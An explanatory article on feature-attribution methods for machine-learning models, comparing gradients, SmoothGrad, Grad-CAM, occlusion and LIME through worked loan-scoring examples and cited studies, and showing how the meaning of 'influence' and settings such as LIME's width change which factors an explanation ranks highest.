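# Explaining AI decisions by highlighting the inputs that influenced them

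## What a factor-highlighting explanation is

A factor-highlighting explanation shows which parts of an input influenced a machine-learning model's decision. The technical name is feature attribution. The explanation is usually a heat map for a photograph. It may be a set of coloured words for a text, or a ranked list of factors, such as missed payments or a short credit history, for a loan file. Developers use these explanations to look for faults in their models, doctors can use them to check what a suggested diagnosis is based on, and lenders can use them to prepare the reasons they must give applicants they refuse.

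Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from the word "influenced", which has several exact meanings, each with its own calculation. The calculations agree for very simple models, but for more complex models they can rank the same factors in opposite orders even when each is done correctly.

### Models, scores and attributions

A model here is a function that takes an input made up of features (the pixels of an image, the words of a text, an applicant's income) and returns a number, the score. A classifier with several labels has one score per label, and an explanation covers one label at a time. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, meant to measure how much each feature influenced the score for this particular input. Usually a positive number means the feature pushed the score up, and a negative number means it pushed the score down. A saliency map is an attribution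 for an image, drawn over it as a heat map. Some explanations give only a set of features as the reasons, without numbers. This set is called a rationale. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that people often get a rationale by taking the top few entries of an attribution.

Many attributions also need a reference, which is an input to compare with the one being explained. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this need to the way people assign blame: anyone who blames an outcome on a cause has in mind what would have happened without it. It is easy to picture a loan file without a missed payment, but removing a pixel from a photograph requires someone to choose what replaces it. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-black image as the reference. Sarpong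 and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list alternatives that include the average of the data, an example from the training set and a blurred copy of the picture. With a reference, one can require completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the input's score minus the reference's score.

### An image, a text and the uses of highlighting

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explained the output of Inception, a Google image classifier, for a single photograph. The classifier's three highest-scoring labels were electric guitar (probability 0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). For each label, the explanation showed the patches of the picture that raised that label's score and greyed out the rest. The guitar was acoustic, but the patches for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake look reasonable.

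In their text example, a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94% of held-out posts right. The explanation for one post highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new set of web pages, split evenly between the two subjects, the same classifier was right 57.3% of the time, not much better than chance.

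Ribeiro and colleagues also tested this debugging use on people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it labelled animals by the snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier before they saw the highlighted images, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study shows that highlights can expose a fault, but it provides little evidence of how often they will, because the audience was expert and the fault was easy to see in a picture.

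A doctor has a similar interest in a single case. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions were concentrated on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions, positive around the edge of each lesion and negative inside it. A specialist could compare this with their own reading of the image. A refused borrower has a different interest. American law requires lenders to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that uses attribution to choose those reasons. All of these uses need the explanation to be faithful, meaning accurate about the model, regardless of how convincing it looks.

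Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, across 16 specific techniques. Twenty wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug a model, while only three mentioned compliance with regulations.

### One decision, or the whole model

An attribution concerns one decision, and it can conflict with a description of what the model relies on overall. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, trained a model to predict which chemical compounds cause mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. One of these, the epoxide group, generally raised the predicted probability, but for almost all the steroids that contained an epoxide, its effect on the prediction was slightly below zero. Chemists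 already knew that steroids are an exception, but anyone who looked only at the overall ranking of substructures would have missed it. Baehrens and colleagues also stress that their explanation concerns the label the model gave, whether or not that label was right.

Explanations of this kind are post-hoc, meaning that they are computed after training, for a model that was not designed to be readable. The alternative is to build a readable model from the start, such as a short decision tree or a scorecard. A simple model needs no further computation to explain it because, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) put it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the best explanation is the model itself. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer readable models where they are feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build readable versions of many modern models, including large language models.

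A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Attribution has a canonical definition for such models, according to *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025). A feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its value at the reference. If each missed payment adds 3 points, and the applicant has one missed payment where the reference has none, that payment contributed 3 points. Attribution becomes open to dispute when the model isn't linear, because a feature's effect levels off at some point or depends on the value of another feature.

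### How the methods arose

The idea of explaining a single decision is older than deep learning. Baehrens and colleagues cite Suermondt, who in 1992 measured how far an expert system's conclusion shifted when he left out one piece of evidence, and Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who in 2008 did much the same with trained classifiers. Baehrens and colleagues proposed using the gradient, the rate at which the predicted probability changes as each feature changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradients to deep image classifiers. They ranked an image's pixels by their influence on the score for one label, which took a single backward pass through the network, and called the result a saliency map. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered up parts of an image to find which mattered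 to the classification.

The best-known general methods came soon after. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up gradients along a straight line from the reference to the input. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, takes its formula from cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee also showed that six earlier methods share the same form, a base value plus one number per feature. Since then, methods have multiplied faster than definitions of what they should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from the main machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve.

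### Which factor mattered most?

Shanklin and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. A lender's model refuses an applicant who has four things against her:

- a short credit history (*h*)
- high utilization (*u*), meaning that she has drawn most of the credit available to her
- a delinquency (*d*), meaning a missed payment
- several recent inquiries (*i*) from other lenders

Each factor equals 1 if present, and all four are 0 for the reference applicant. The score is the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the probability that she defaults divided by the probability that she does not, so a higher score is worse. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Short history and high utilization add 4, but only when they occur together:

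score = 4*hu* + 3*d* + 2.5*i*  (the "both" version)

They also mention the opposite arrangement, in which a penalty applies if either of two factors is present. With the same numbers it becomes:

score = 4(*h* + *u* − *hu*) + 3*d* + 2.5*i*  (the "either" version)

The applicant scores 9.5 in both versions, and the reference applicant scores 0. The versions come apart only when history and utilization differ from each other. With delinquency and inquiries left in place, the scores are:

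| Short history | High utilization | "Both" version | "Either" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| yes | no | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| no | yes | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| no | no | 5.5 | 5.5 |

In the "both" version, any of the three factors could be called the most important. Removing either short history or utilization eliminates four points, so the case for each is equally strong. The case for delinquency is that it accounts for three points by itself, while the other two factors share four. In the "either" version, history and utilization each look irrelevant because removing only one changes nothing, yet together they account for four points against the applicant. More data about the model would not settle which factor mattered most, because the table already shows everything about how history and utilization work.

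### Three meanings of influence

This leaves open which question the explanation should answer. Someone may want to know how the score responds to a small change in a feature, what happens to the score when the feature is removed, or what share of the total the feature should carry. These questions have different answers in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. The score is the smaller of two numbers, the input is 1 and 3, and the reference is 0 and 0. This is like having one left glove and three right gloves, with the score as the number of complete pairs, which is 1.

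A slight increase in the first number raises the score by the same amount, while a slight change in the second has no effect, so the influences on the small-change reading are 1 and 0. Removing either number by setting it to 0 lowers the score to 0, so the removal effects are 1 and 1. These cannot be shares, because they add up to 2 and there is only 1 to divide. Integrated gradients gives shares of 1 and 0, while the game-theoretic formula behind SHAP gives a half each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who designed integrated gradients, concede that a preference between the two results is "somewhat subjective".

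The problem with shares is general. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that completeness gives only one equation, while each feature adds an unknown. Infinitely many attributions therefore satisfy it, and choosing one requires further rules.

The first two meanings can give different answers even in a model with a single feature. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. When the feature is at 2, a small change to it has no effect, yet the feature accounts for the whole score. In a linear model, all three meanings use the same weight. This is why delinquency and inquiries, which enter the sum separately in the loan example, get 3 and 2.5 under every meaning. Only the values for history and utilization depend on which meaning is used.

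### Facts about the model and facts about the world

All three meanings concern the model, not whether a feature carries information about the true answer or causes anything. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes these questions by defining when a feature is irrelevant in each sense. A feature is irrelevant to the model's function if the output never depends on it. It is statistically irrelevant if knowing it reveals nothing about the true outcome, either by itself or once the other features are known. It is irrelevant to prediction if the best possible model without it does as well as the best possible model with it. It is causally irrelevant if intervening to change its value would not change the probability of the outcome.

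Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of these coincide under particular conditions and give counterexamples where the conditions fail. If two fair coins are tossed and the outcome equals 1 when they land differently, seeing one coin doesn't help predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. Association and causation coincide when an experimenter assigns the feature's value at random, but features such as missed payments aren't assigned that way.

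Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the answer the model had to predict. If a model learned this correlation, an accurate attribution would rank the ID number near the top. The number was informative in that dataset, but changing it would not affect a patient's health. Conversely, if a file records income twice, a model may use only one entry, and the other gets an attribution of zero even though it is just as informative.

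Sarpong and Commey count confusing attributions with causal effects among the major sources of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. In the loan file, deleting the delinquency lowers the score by 3, even if the deletion is a clerical error and the borrower is as likely to default as before. If her notice lists high utilization as a reason, she learns something about the lender's model, but no calculation on the model alone can show whether paying down her cards would make her a safer borrower.

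## Sensitivity to small changes in an input

One way to measure a feature's influence is by how fast the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. This rate is the partial derivative of the score with respect to the feature. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, and a gradient attribution uses them directly as the features' influences. If the derivative for a pixel is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. The derivative doesn't measure the effect of blacking the pixel out or changing it together with its neighbours.

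Simonyan and colleagues justified this by analogy with a linear model. Near any one image, a network's score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the gradient gives the weights. Estimating these weights by changing one value at a time would be slow, because a 224-by-224 colour image contains 150,528 values. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, finds them all in one pass. It starts at the score and works back through the layers, multiplying by each layer's rate of change. Many image networks contain ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. During backpropagation, a ReLU passes the gradient back only if its input was positive.

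Turning the result into a picture involves further choices. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three derivatives, ignoring its sign. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that ignoring signs gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs. The gradient can be positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright one, even though both are evidence for "ball". Without signs, however, the map no longer shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. *SmoothGrad* also capped the few most extreme values, because otherwise a map could be almost entirely black.

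### Saturation in the loan example

The loan factors are either present or absent, but the formulas also accept values in between, so it is possible to take derivatives. In the "both" version, the derivative for short history is 4*u* and the derivative for utilization is 4*h*. In the "either" version they are 4(1 − *u*) and 4(1 − *h*). For the applicant with all four factors, the gradients in the order history, utilization, delinquency, inquiries are:

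- "both" version: (4, 4, 3, 2.5)
- "either" version: (0, 0, 3, 2.5)

The entries add up to 13.5 and 5.5, while the score is 9.5 in both versions. The entries are rates, so they need not add up to the score.

The two zeros are an example of saturation. Either factor alone triggers the whole penalty, so a slight reduction in the other changes nothing. Reducing both by a tenth lowers the score by only 0.04, although removing both lowers it by 4. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem in image networks, where a feature can have a strong effect overall but a small derivative at a particular image. Integrated gradients and related methods are meant to solve this by measuring how the output changes over a larger change in the input.

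For yes-or-no features like short history in the loan example, the gradient also depends on how the formula behaves at values that no applicant can have. Photographs mostly avoid this problem. If the lender replaced 4*hu* with 4*h*²*u*, every real applicant would get the same score, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. But the derivative for short history would double to 8, and history would appear to matter twice as much as utilization.

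### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs are usually grainy, with bright specks scattered over areas that look irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate over very short distances. To check, they moved gradually from one image to a copy with so little added noise that a person could not tell the two apart. The network labelled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, has three steps:

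1. Make about 50 copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Compute the gradient map of every copy.
3. Average the maps.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of an image. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent to the researchers than maps from plain gradients or integrated gradients. The researchers compared the maps by eye because nobody had a correct map to check them against.

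*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that SmoothGrad's average is the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the score averaged over noisy versions of the input. A SmoothGrad map therefore accurately describes a smoothed model, which may differ from the one that made the decision. Some of the noisy copies also contain impossible pixel values, darker than black or brighter than white, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in the map to these values.

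SmoothGrad doesn't fix saturation in the loan example. In the "either" version, the noise pushes utilization above 1 as often as below it, so the effects on the derivative for history cancel and the average derivative is still 0.

Researchers still disagree about whether the graininess is noise. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that it reflects sharp changes in the network's own function. They trained networks that differed only in how much the corner of the ReLU was rounded off. On three image datasets, the gradient maps were grainier on average when the units were closer to a standard ReLU. This is good evidence that the grain comes from the network, but it doesn't show that any particular speck mattered to the decision. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats the question as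 open and uses SmoothGrad anyway, with settings close to the original ones.

### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, got sharper pictures by changing the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU whose input was negative. Their method, guided backpropagation, also blocks it wherever the signal from the layers above is negative, so only units that increase the output pass anything on. A pixel then shows up only if an unbroken chain of active units and positive effects connects it to the output, as *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains.

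Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that guided backpropagation does not produce a true gradient. Wang and colleagues object that it cannot identify features that lower the score. It can also miss features that raise the score. Suppose brightening a pixel lowers a hidden unit's value at a rate of 3, and raising that value lowers the score at a rate of 2. Brightening the pixel then raises the score at a rate of 6, but guided backpropagation gives the pixel 0 because the signal arriving at the unit is negative.

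The maps also depend little on which label they are meant to explain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took photographs containing two kinds of object, made a map for one of them, and asked 43 online workers which object the map showed. With guided backpropagation, the workers were right 44% of the time, no better than guessing.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, the method that Selvaraju and colleagues proposed instead, stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network processes an image into feature maps, which are grids recording how strongly a learned pattern is present at each location. The last of these layers usually responds to large patterns such as parts of objects, and still keeps track of where they are. For a chosen label, Grad-CAM works as follows:

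1. Compute the gradient of the label's score with respect to every cell of every feature map in that layer.
2. Average the gradients over each map, which gives the map one weight.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
4. Set negative totals to zero, which leaves only the locations that count in favour of the label.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and draw it as a heat map.

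Suppose two maps have weights 0.5 and −1. A cell where they have the values 3 and 1 gets a total of 0.5 and stays in the picture. A cell where they have the values 1 and 2 gets −1.5, which becomes 0.

A Grad-CAM map is coarse because its grid has few cells. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block about 16 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. Enlarging the grid smooths the edges between blocks but adds no detail. The averaging in step 2 also loses information. If a pattern raises the score on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, its weight is zero and it disappears from the explanation. To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map. Workers identified the right object in 61% of these combined pictures.

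Coarse maps can still reveal a fault in a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. In those pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

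The evidence that Grad-CAM maps are faithful is weaker. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with the drop in the network's score when they covered each patch of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For guided backpropagation, it was 0.168. In another test, they altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the animals. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a neat map for a label is no evidence that the network gave that label a substantial probability.

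### How literal is the gradient?

The argument for the plain gradient is that it requires only the model and its input. Nobody has to choose a reference, decide what should replace a missing pixel or fit a simpler model to the original. On this view, the grainy maps and zero gradients correctly describe how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. A later section covers a proof that gradients answer one local question reliably. But a refused applicant or a doctor is rarely asking about a tiny change.

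Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection. Most classifiers compute a raw score for each label and convert the scores into probabilities with softmax, a function that depends only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same function of the input to every raw score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each raw score by the gradient of the added function.

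Suppose the lender's network produces a raw score for default and another for repayment, and the log-odds of default are the default score minus the repayment score. If the default score is the "both" formula and the repayment score is 0, adding 10*i* to each score leaves every applicant's probability of default unchanged. But the gradient of the default score changes from (4, 4, 3, 2.5) to (4, 4, 3, 12.5), which moves inquiries from last place to first.

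Explaining the log-odds avoids this problem because the added term cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a fine ripple can cause similar trouble even for the training loss, which depends only on the probabilities. A ripple 0.001 high changes the loss by at most 0.001, but its slope can be 10 or more if the ripple is rapid enough. Srinivas and Fleuret constructed these cases by hand, so the cases don't show that ordinary networks contain large hidden terms. Still, standard training does nothing to prevent a term common to all the raw scores, because such a term doesn't affect the loss.

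Srinivas and Fleuret offer a possible explanation for why gradient maps so often pick out the object. They suggest that a network's raw scores also work as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this model. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Training that improved this implicit model made the gradients clearer, and training that damaged it made them noisier. The improved network's gradients were even better than the ordinary network's gradients at finding pixels that had little effect on the ordinary network's output. A clear outline of a dog may therefore show what dogs look like more than how the network told this dog from a cat. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using raw-score gradients for interpretation where there is an alternative.

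### Training models for clearer maps

Developers can train a network to have cleaner gradients, rather than cleaning up each map afterwards. Much of this work uses adversarial training, in which the developer slightly alters each training image in the way that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes gradient maps sparse, with most entries close to zero.

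In a linear model, if an attacker may change every pixel by at most ε, the worst attack changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training against such attacks therefore penalizes that sum, which is known to drive many weights to zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinite data, infinitely many units and vanishingly small attacks. Their proof uses a close variant of standard adversarial training and doesn't cover deep networks, but in their experiments on deeper networks, training with small attacks also made the maps sparser while keeping accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

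Stronger attacks cost more. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. These are their results for plain gradients on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Output instability (lower is better) |
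|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |

Output instability measures how much a map changes relative to the change in the network's outputs. Adversarial training increased it on all three datasets, even though the maps were more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images. Blurring reduced it, but with their main filter, ordinary networks still had the most stable plain-gradient maps by this measure. With a median filter, the maps were more stable than those of ordinary networks on two of the three datasets. Accuracy fell most on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with blurring.

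Bhusal and colleagues also showed the maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. The adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on the two datasets the pictures came from, so the students placed more trust in the less accurate networks.

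## The effect of removing an input

Another way to measure a feature's influence is to take the feature out of the input and see how much the score changes. The removal effect is the score with the feature minus the score without it, while every other feature stays as it was. In the loan example, removing a factor can mean setting it to 0. For the applicant with all four factors, the removal effects in the order history, utilization, delinquency, inquiries are:

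- "both" version: (4, 4, 3, 2.5)
- "either" version: (0, 0, 3, 2.5)

The removal effects match the gradients only because every formula is linear in each factor. Replacing 4*hu* with 4*h*²*u* doubles the derivative for short history but leaves its removal effect at 4, because removal compares two files that real applicants can have. Removal also works when a single feature's effect has levelled off (saturation), because taking the feature away still lowers the score.

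It doesn't solve saturation between two features, so history and utilization still get 0 in the "either" version. In the "both" version, the same four points count twice, once for each feature.

### Covering parts of an image

Occlusion applies this idea to photographs and needs no access to the inside of the model. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus tested whether a classifier recognized the object itself or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how this produces a heat map. The square moves in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, and the map shows how much the probability changed at each position. A 16-pixel square moving 16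 pixels at a time needs 196 runs of the model to cover a 224-by-224-pixel image.

One of their photographs showed a Pomeranian and a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to some lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside a network may therefore have little effect on the decision. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model does locate objects, though they showed only three photographs as examples.

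Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that removing one feature measures an individual causal effect, the difference an intervention makes in a single case. Removing the feature changes only the model's input, so the effect is on the score, not on whether a borrower repays.

### How LIME works

Removing one part at a time doesn't show what happens when several parts are missing together. LIME, the method from Ribeiro and colleagues, removes parts in random combinations and summarizes the results with a small linear model:

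1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize. These are words in a text, or patches of adjoining, similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed. A removed word disappears, and a removed patch turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
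5. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from which parts are present. Errors on copies with large weights count for more.
6. Report the linear model's coefficients as the attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues also limited the number of parts in the linear model so that people could understand the result. For the guitar photograph, the limit was ten. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

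They acknowledged that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is everywhere in the picture. They also acknowledged that no linear model will describe the original model well if it is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing users the result.

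For tables of data such as loan files, LIME works slightly differently. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the public software. By default it sorts the values of each numerical feature into four bins. It makes a copy by choosing a bin at random for each feature and then a random value within that bin. The linear model uses only whether each value is in the same bin as the original. If *k* features are in a different bin, the copy's weight is

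exp(−*k* / 2ν²)

where ν is a setting called the width. A small width concentrates the weight on copies that differ in few features.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough copies, LIME gives a coefficient of 0 to features the model never uses, and if the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own. But the explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into. Two applicants who share every bin get the same explanation apart from sampling noise, while a small rise in income that crosses a boundary can change it completely.

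### The width changes the answer

The loan example has only sixteen combinations of factors, so the linear model can use all of them and there is no sampling noise. The coefficients for delinquency and inquiries are 3 and 2.5 at every width. Using the weight formula above, with *k* as the number of factors removed, history and utilization each get:

| Width | "Both" version | "Either" version |
|---|---|---|
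| Very large (equal weights) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 (the software's default for four features) | 2.22 | 1.78 |
| 0.75 | 2.83 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 0.48 |
| Approaching 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The coefficient for history is a weighted average of its removal effects. In the "both" version, removing history lowers the score by 4 if utilization is present and has no effect if it is absent. If *p* is the share of the total weight on copies that keep utilization, the average is 4*p*. In the "either" version, removing history lowers the score by 4 only if utilization is absent, so the average is 4(1 − *p*). With equal weights *p* is one half, and as the width shrinks it approaches 1. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proved the general result for both extremes. Equal weights give each feature its average removal effect over all combinations of the others, which game theorists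 call the Banzhaf value. Putting all the weight on the original and the copies with one feature removed gives the same numbers as occlusion.

Suppose the lender using the "both" version must name two reasons for the refusal. Delinquency and inquiries have the largest coefficients at the default width, but history and utilization do at a width of 0.5. Neither result is an error, even though both describe the same model and applicant.

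The width can reverse a factor's sign. If the lender's formula contained 4*hu* − 3*h*, a short history would raise the score by 1 for applicants with high utilization and lower it by 3 for everyone else. For this applicant, LIME would give history a weight of −0.78 at the default width and +0.52 at a width of 0.5.

Something similar happens with real data. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trained a model on 80% of a German credit dataset with 1,000 records and 20 features, then ran LIME on the remaining records at one width and again at half that width. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign. Part of this could be sampling noise, because repeated runs of LIME at a single width can also differ. Even so, a lender who used these signs to tell applicants what helped or hurt them would sometimes say the opposite of what another reasonable width implies. *Explaining the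 Explainer* (2020), a mathematical analysis of LIME, advises against giving much weight to the size of the coefficients, because that size depends on the width.

No width is obviously right. The default is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, which is too large to be truly local according to *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025). The weight formula supports this criticism, because at the default width a copy with every feature changed still counts 41% as much as an unaltered one, however many features there are.

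Some variants of LIME choose the width automatically. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes one, OptiLIME, that searches for a width at which the linear model fits well and changes little between runs. This reduces noise but doesn't establish which width suits the user's question. In the loan example, every width gives the same result on each run because all sixteen combinations are available, and the fit keeps improving as the width shrinks towards single removals.

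The linear model can also miss the score it is meant to explain. At the default width it predicts 8.71 for the applicant in the "both" version and 10.29 in the "either" version, but her score is 9.5 in each. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found that LIME regularly missed the model's score. Their alternative forces the linear model to match that score exactly and lets the user set how local the explanation should be. It beat LIME at finding explanations that hold for other inputs with the same linear score, which is the goal they designed it for.

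People who read an explanation rarely see these settings. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) ran LIME with 200 copies and a width of 0.1, while *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) used 5,000 copies. Both call the result LIME. The second paper warns that people who receive explanations can't tell a meaningful difference from an artefact of the method. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers report such choices along with the attribution.

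### What "removed" means

So far, removing a loan factor has meant setting it to 0. A lender could instead replace it with values from other applicants and average the resulting scores. Suppose 30% of all applicants have high utilization, but 80% of those who share this applicant's other three factors do. In the "both" version, the removal effect of utilization is then:

| Replacement for high utilization | Average score without it | Removal effect |
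|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Values from all applicants | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Values from similar applicants | 8.7 | 0.8 |

Inserting the average value, 0.3, also gives 2.8, because the score is linear in utilization alone. With a curved model, the score at the average value would generally differ from the average score.

Ways to remove part of a photograph include covering it with a grey or black patch, replacing it with random pixels, blurring it, and filling it in with an image generator. Each can leave some of the original information in place. A black patch changes little on a black object, and Covert and colleagues note that blurring doesn't remove large shapes such as mountains.

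They make a similar objection to LIME for tables. When LIME removes a feature that has a few fixed values, it draws a replacement from the values the input does not have. For a yes-or-no feature, this always means switching to the opposite answer, so "removing" the fact that an applicant has no delinquency gives her one.

### Three choices behind many methods

Covert and colleagues showed that 26 explanation methods follow from three choices: how to remove features, which output to examine, and how to summarize the results for each feature. These methods differ from occlusion in only one choice each:

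| Method | Removal | Output examined | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fixed filling | Score | Effect of removing one part |
| Prediction difference analysis | Values from similar cases | Score | Effect of removing one part |
| CXPlain | Fixed filling | Error against the true label | Effect of removing one part |
| RISE | Fixed filling | Score | Average score over random copies that keep the part |
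| LIME for images | Fixed filling | Score | Coefficient in a linear model |

The choice of which output to explain matters when the model is wrong. If the applicant would have repaid, removing the delinquency lowers her score by 3 and makes the prediction more accurate, so the delinquency's effect is positive on the score but negative on accuracy.

The summary also affects how to read the numbers. If RISE keeps each factor with probability one half in the "both" version, even a factor that the model ignores gets 3.75, the average score over all combinations, so only differences between RISE's numbers are informative. Other summaries average removal effects over every order of removal, which is the basis of SHAP, or select a small set of features that is enough to keep the score high.

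Since the choices are independent, researchers can combine them freely, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods this way. Two methods may therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to the idea behind either. For example, occlusion with grey squares and LIME with blurred patches differ both in how they fill in the removed input and in how they summarize the effects, so comparing them doesn't show which choice caused the difference in results.

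### Inputs the model has never seen

Crude removal often creates an off-distribution input, one unlike those in the training data. The change in score then reflects both the loss of the feature and the effect of the strange replacement. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that models tend to be confident about data unlike any they have seen, so a model may score a masked photograph confidently even if it can't handle the mask.

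The problem is harder to notice in a loan file. Suppose a short history and high utilization always occur together in the lender's data. The "both" and "either" versions then give every real applicant the same score, but removing history by setting it to 0 has an effect of 4 in one version and 0 in the other. The difference comes entirely from files that never occur, on which nobody has checked the model's predictions.

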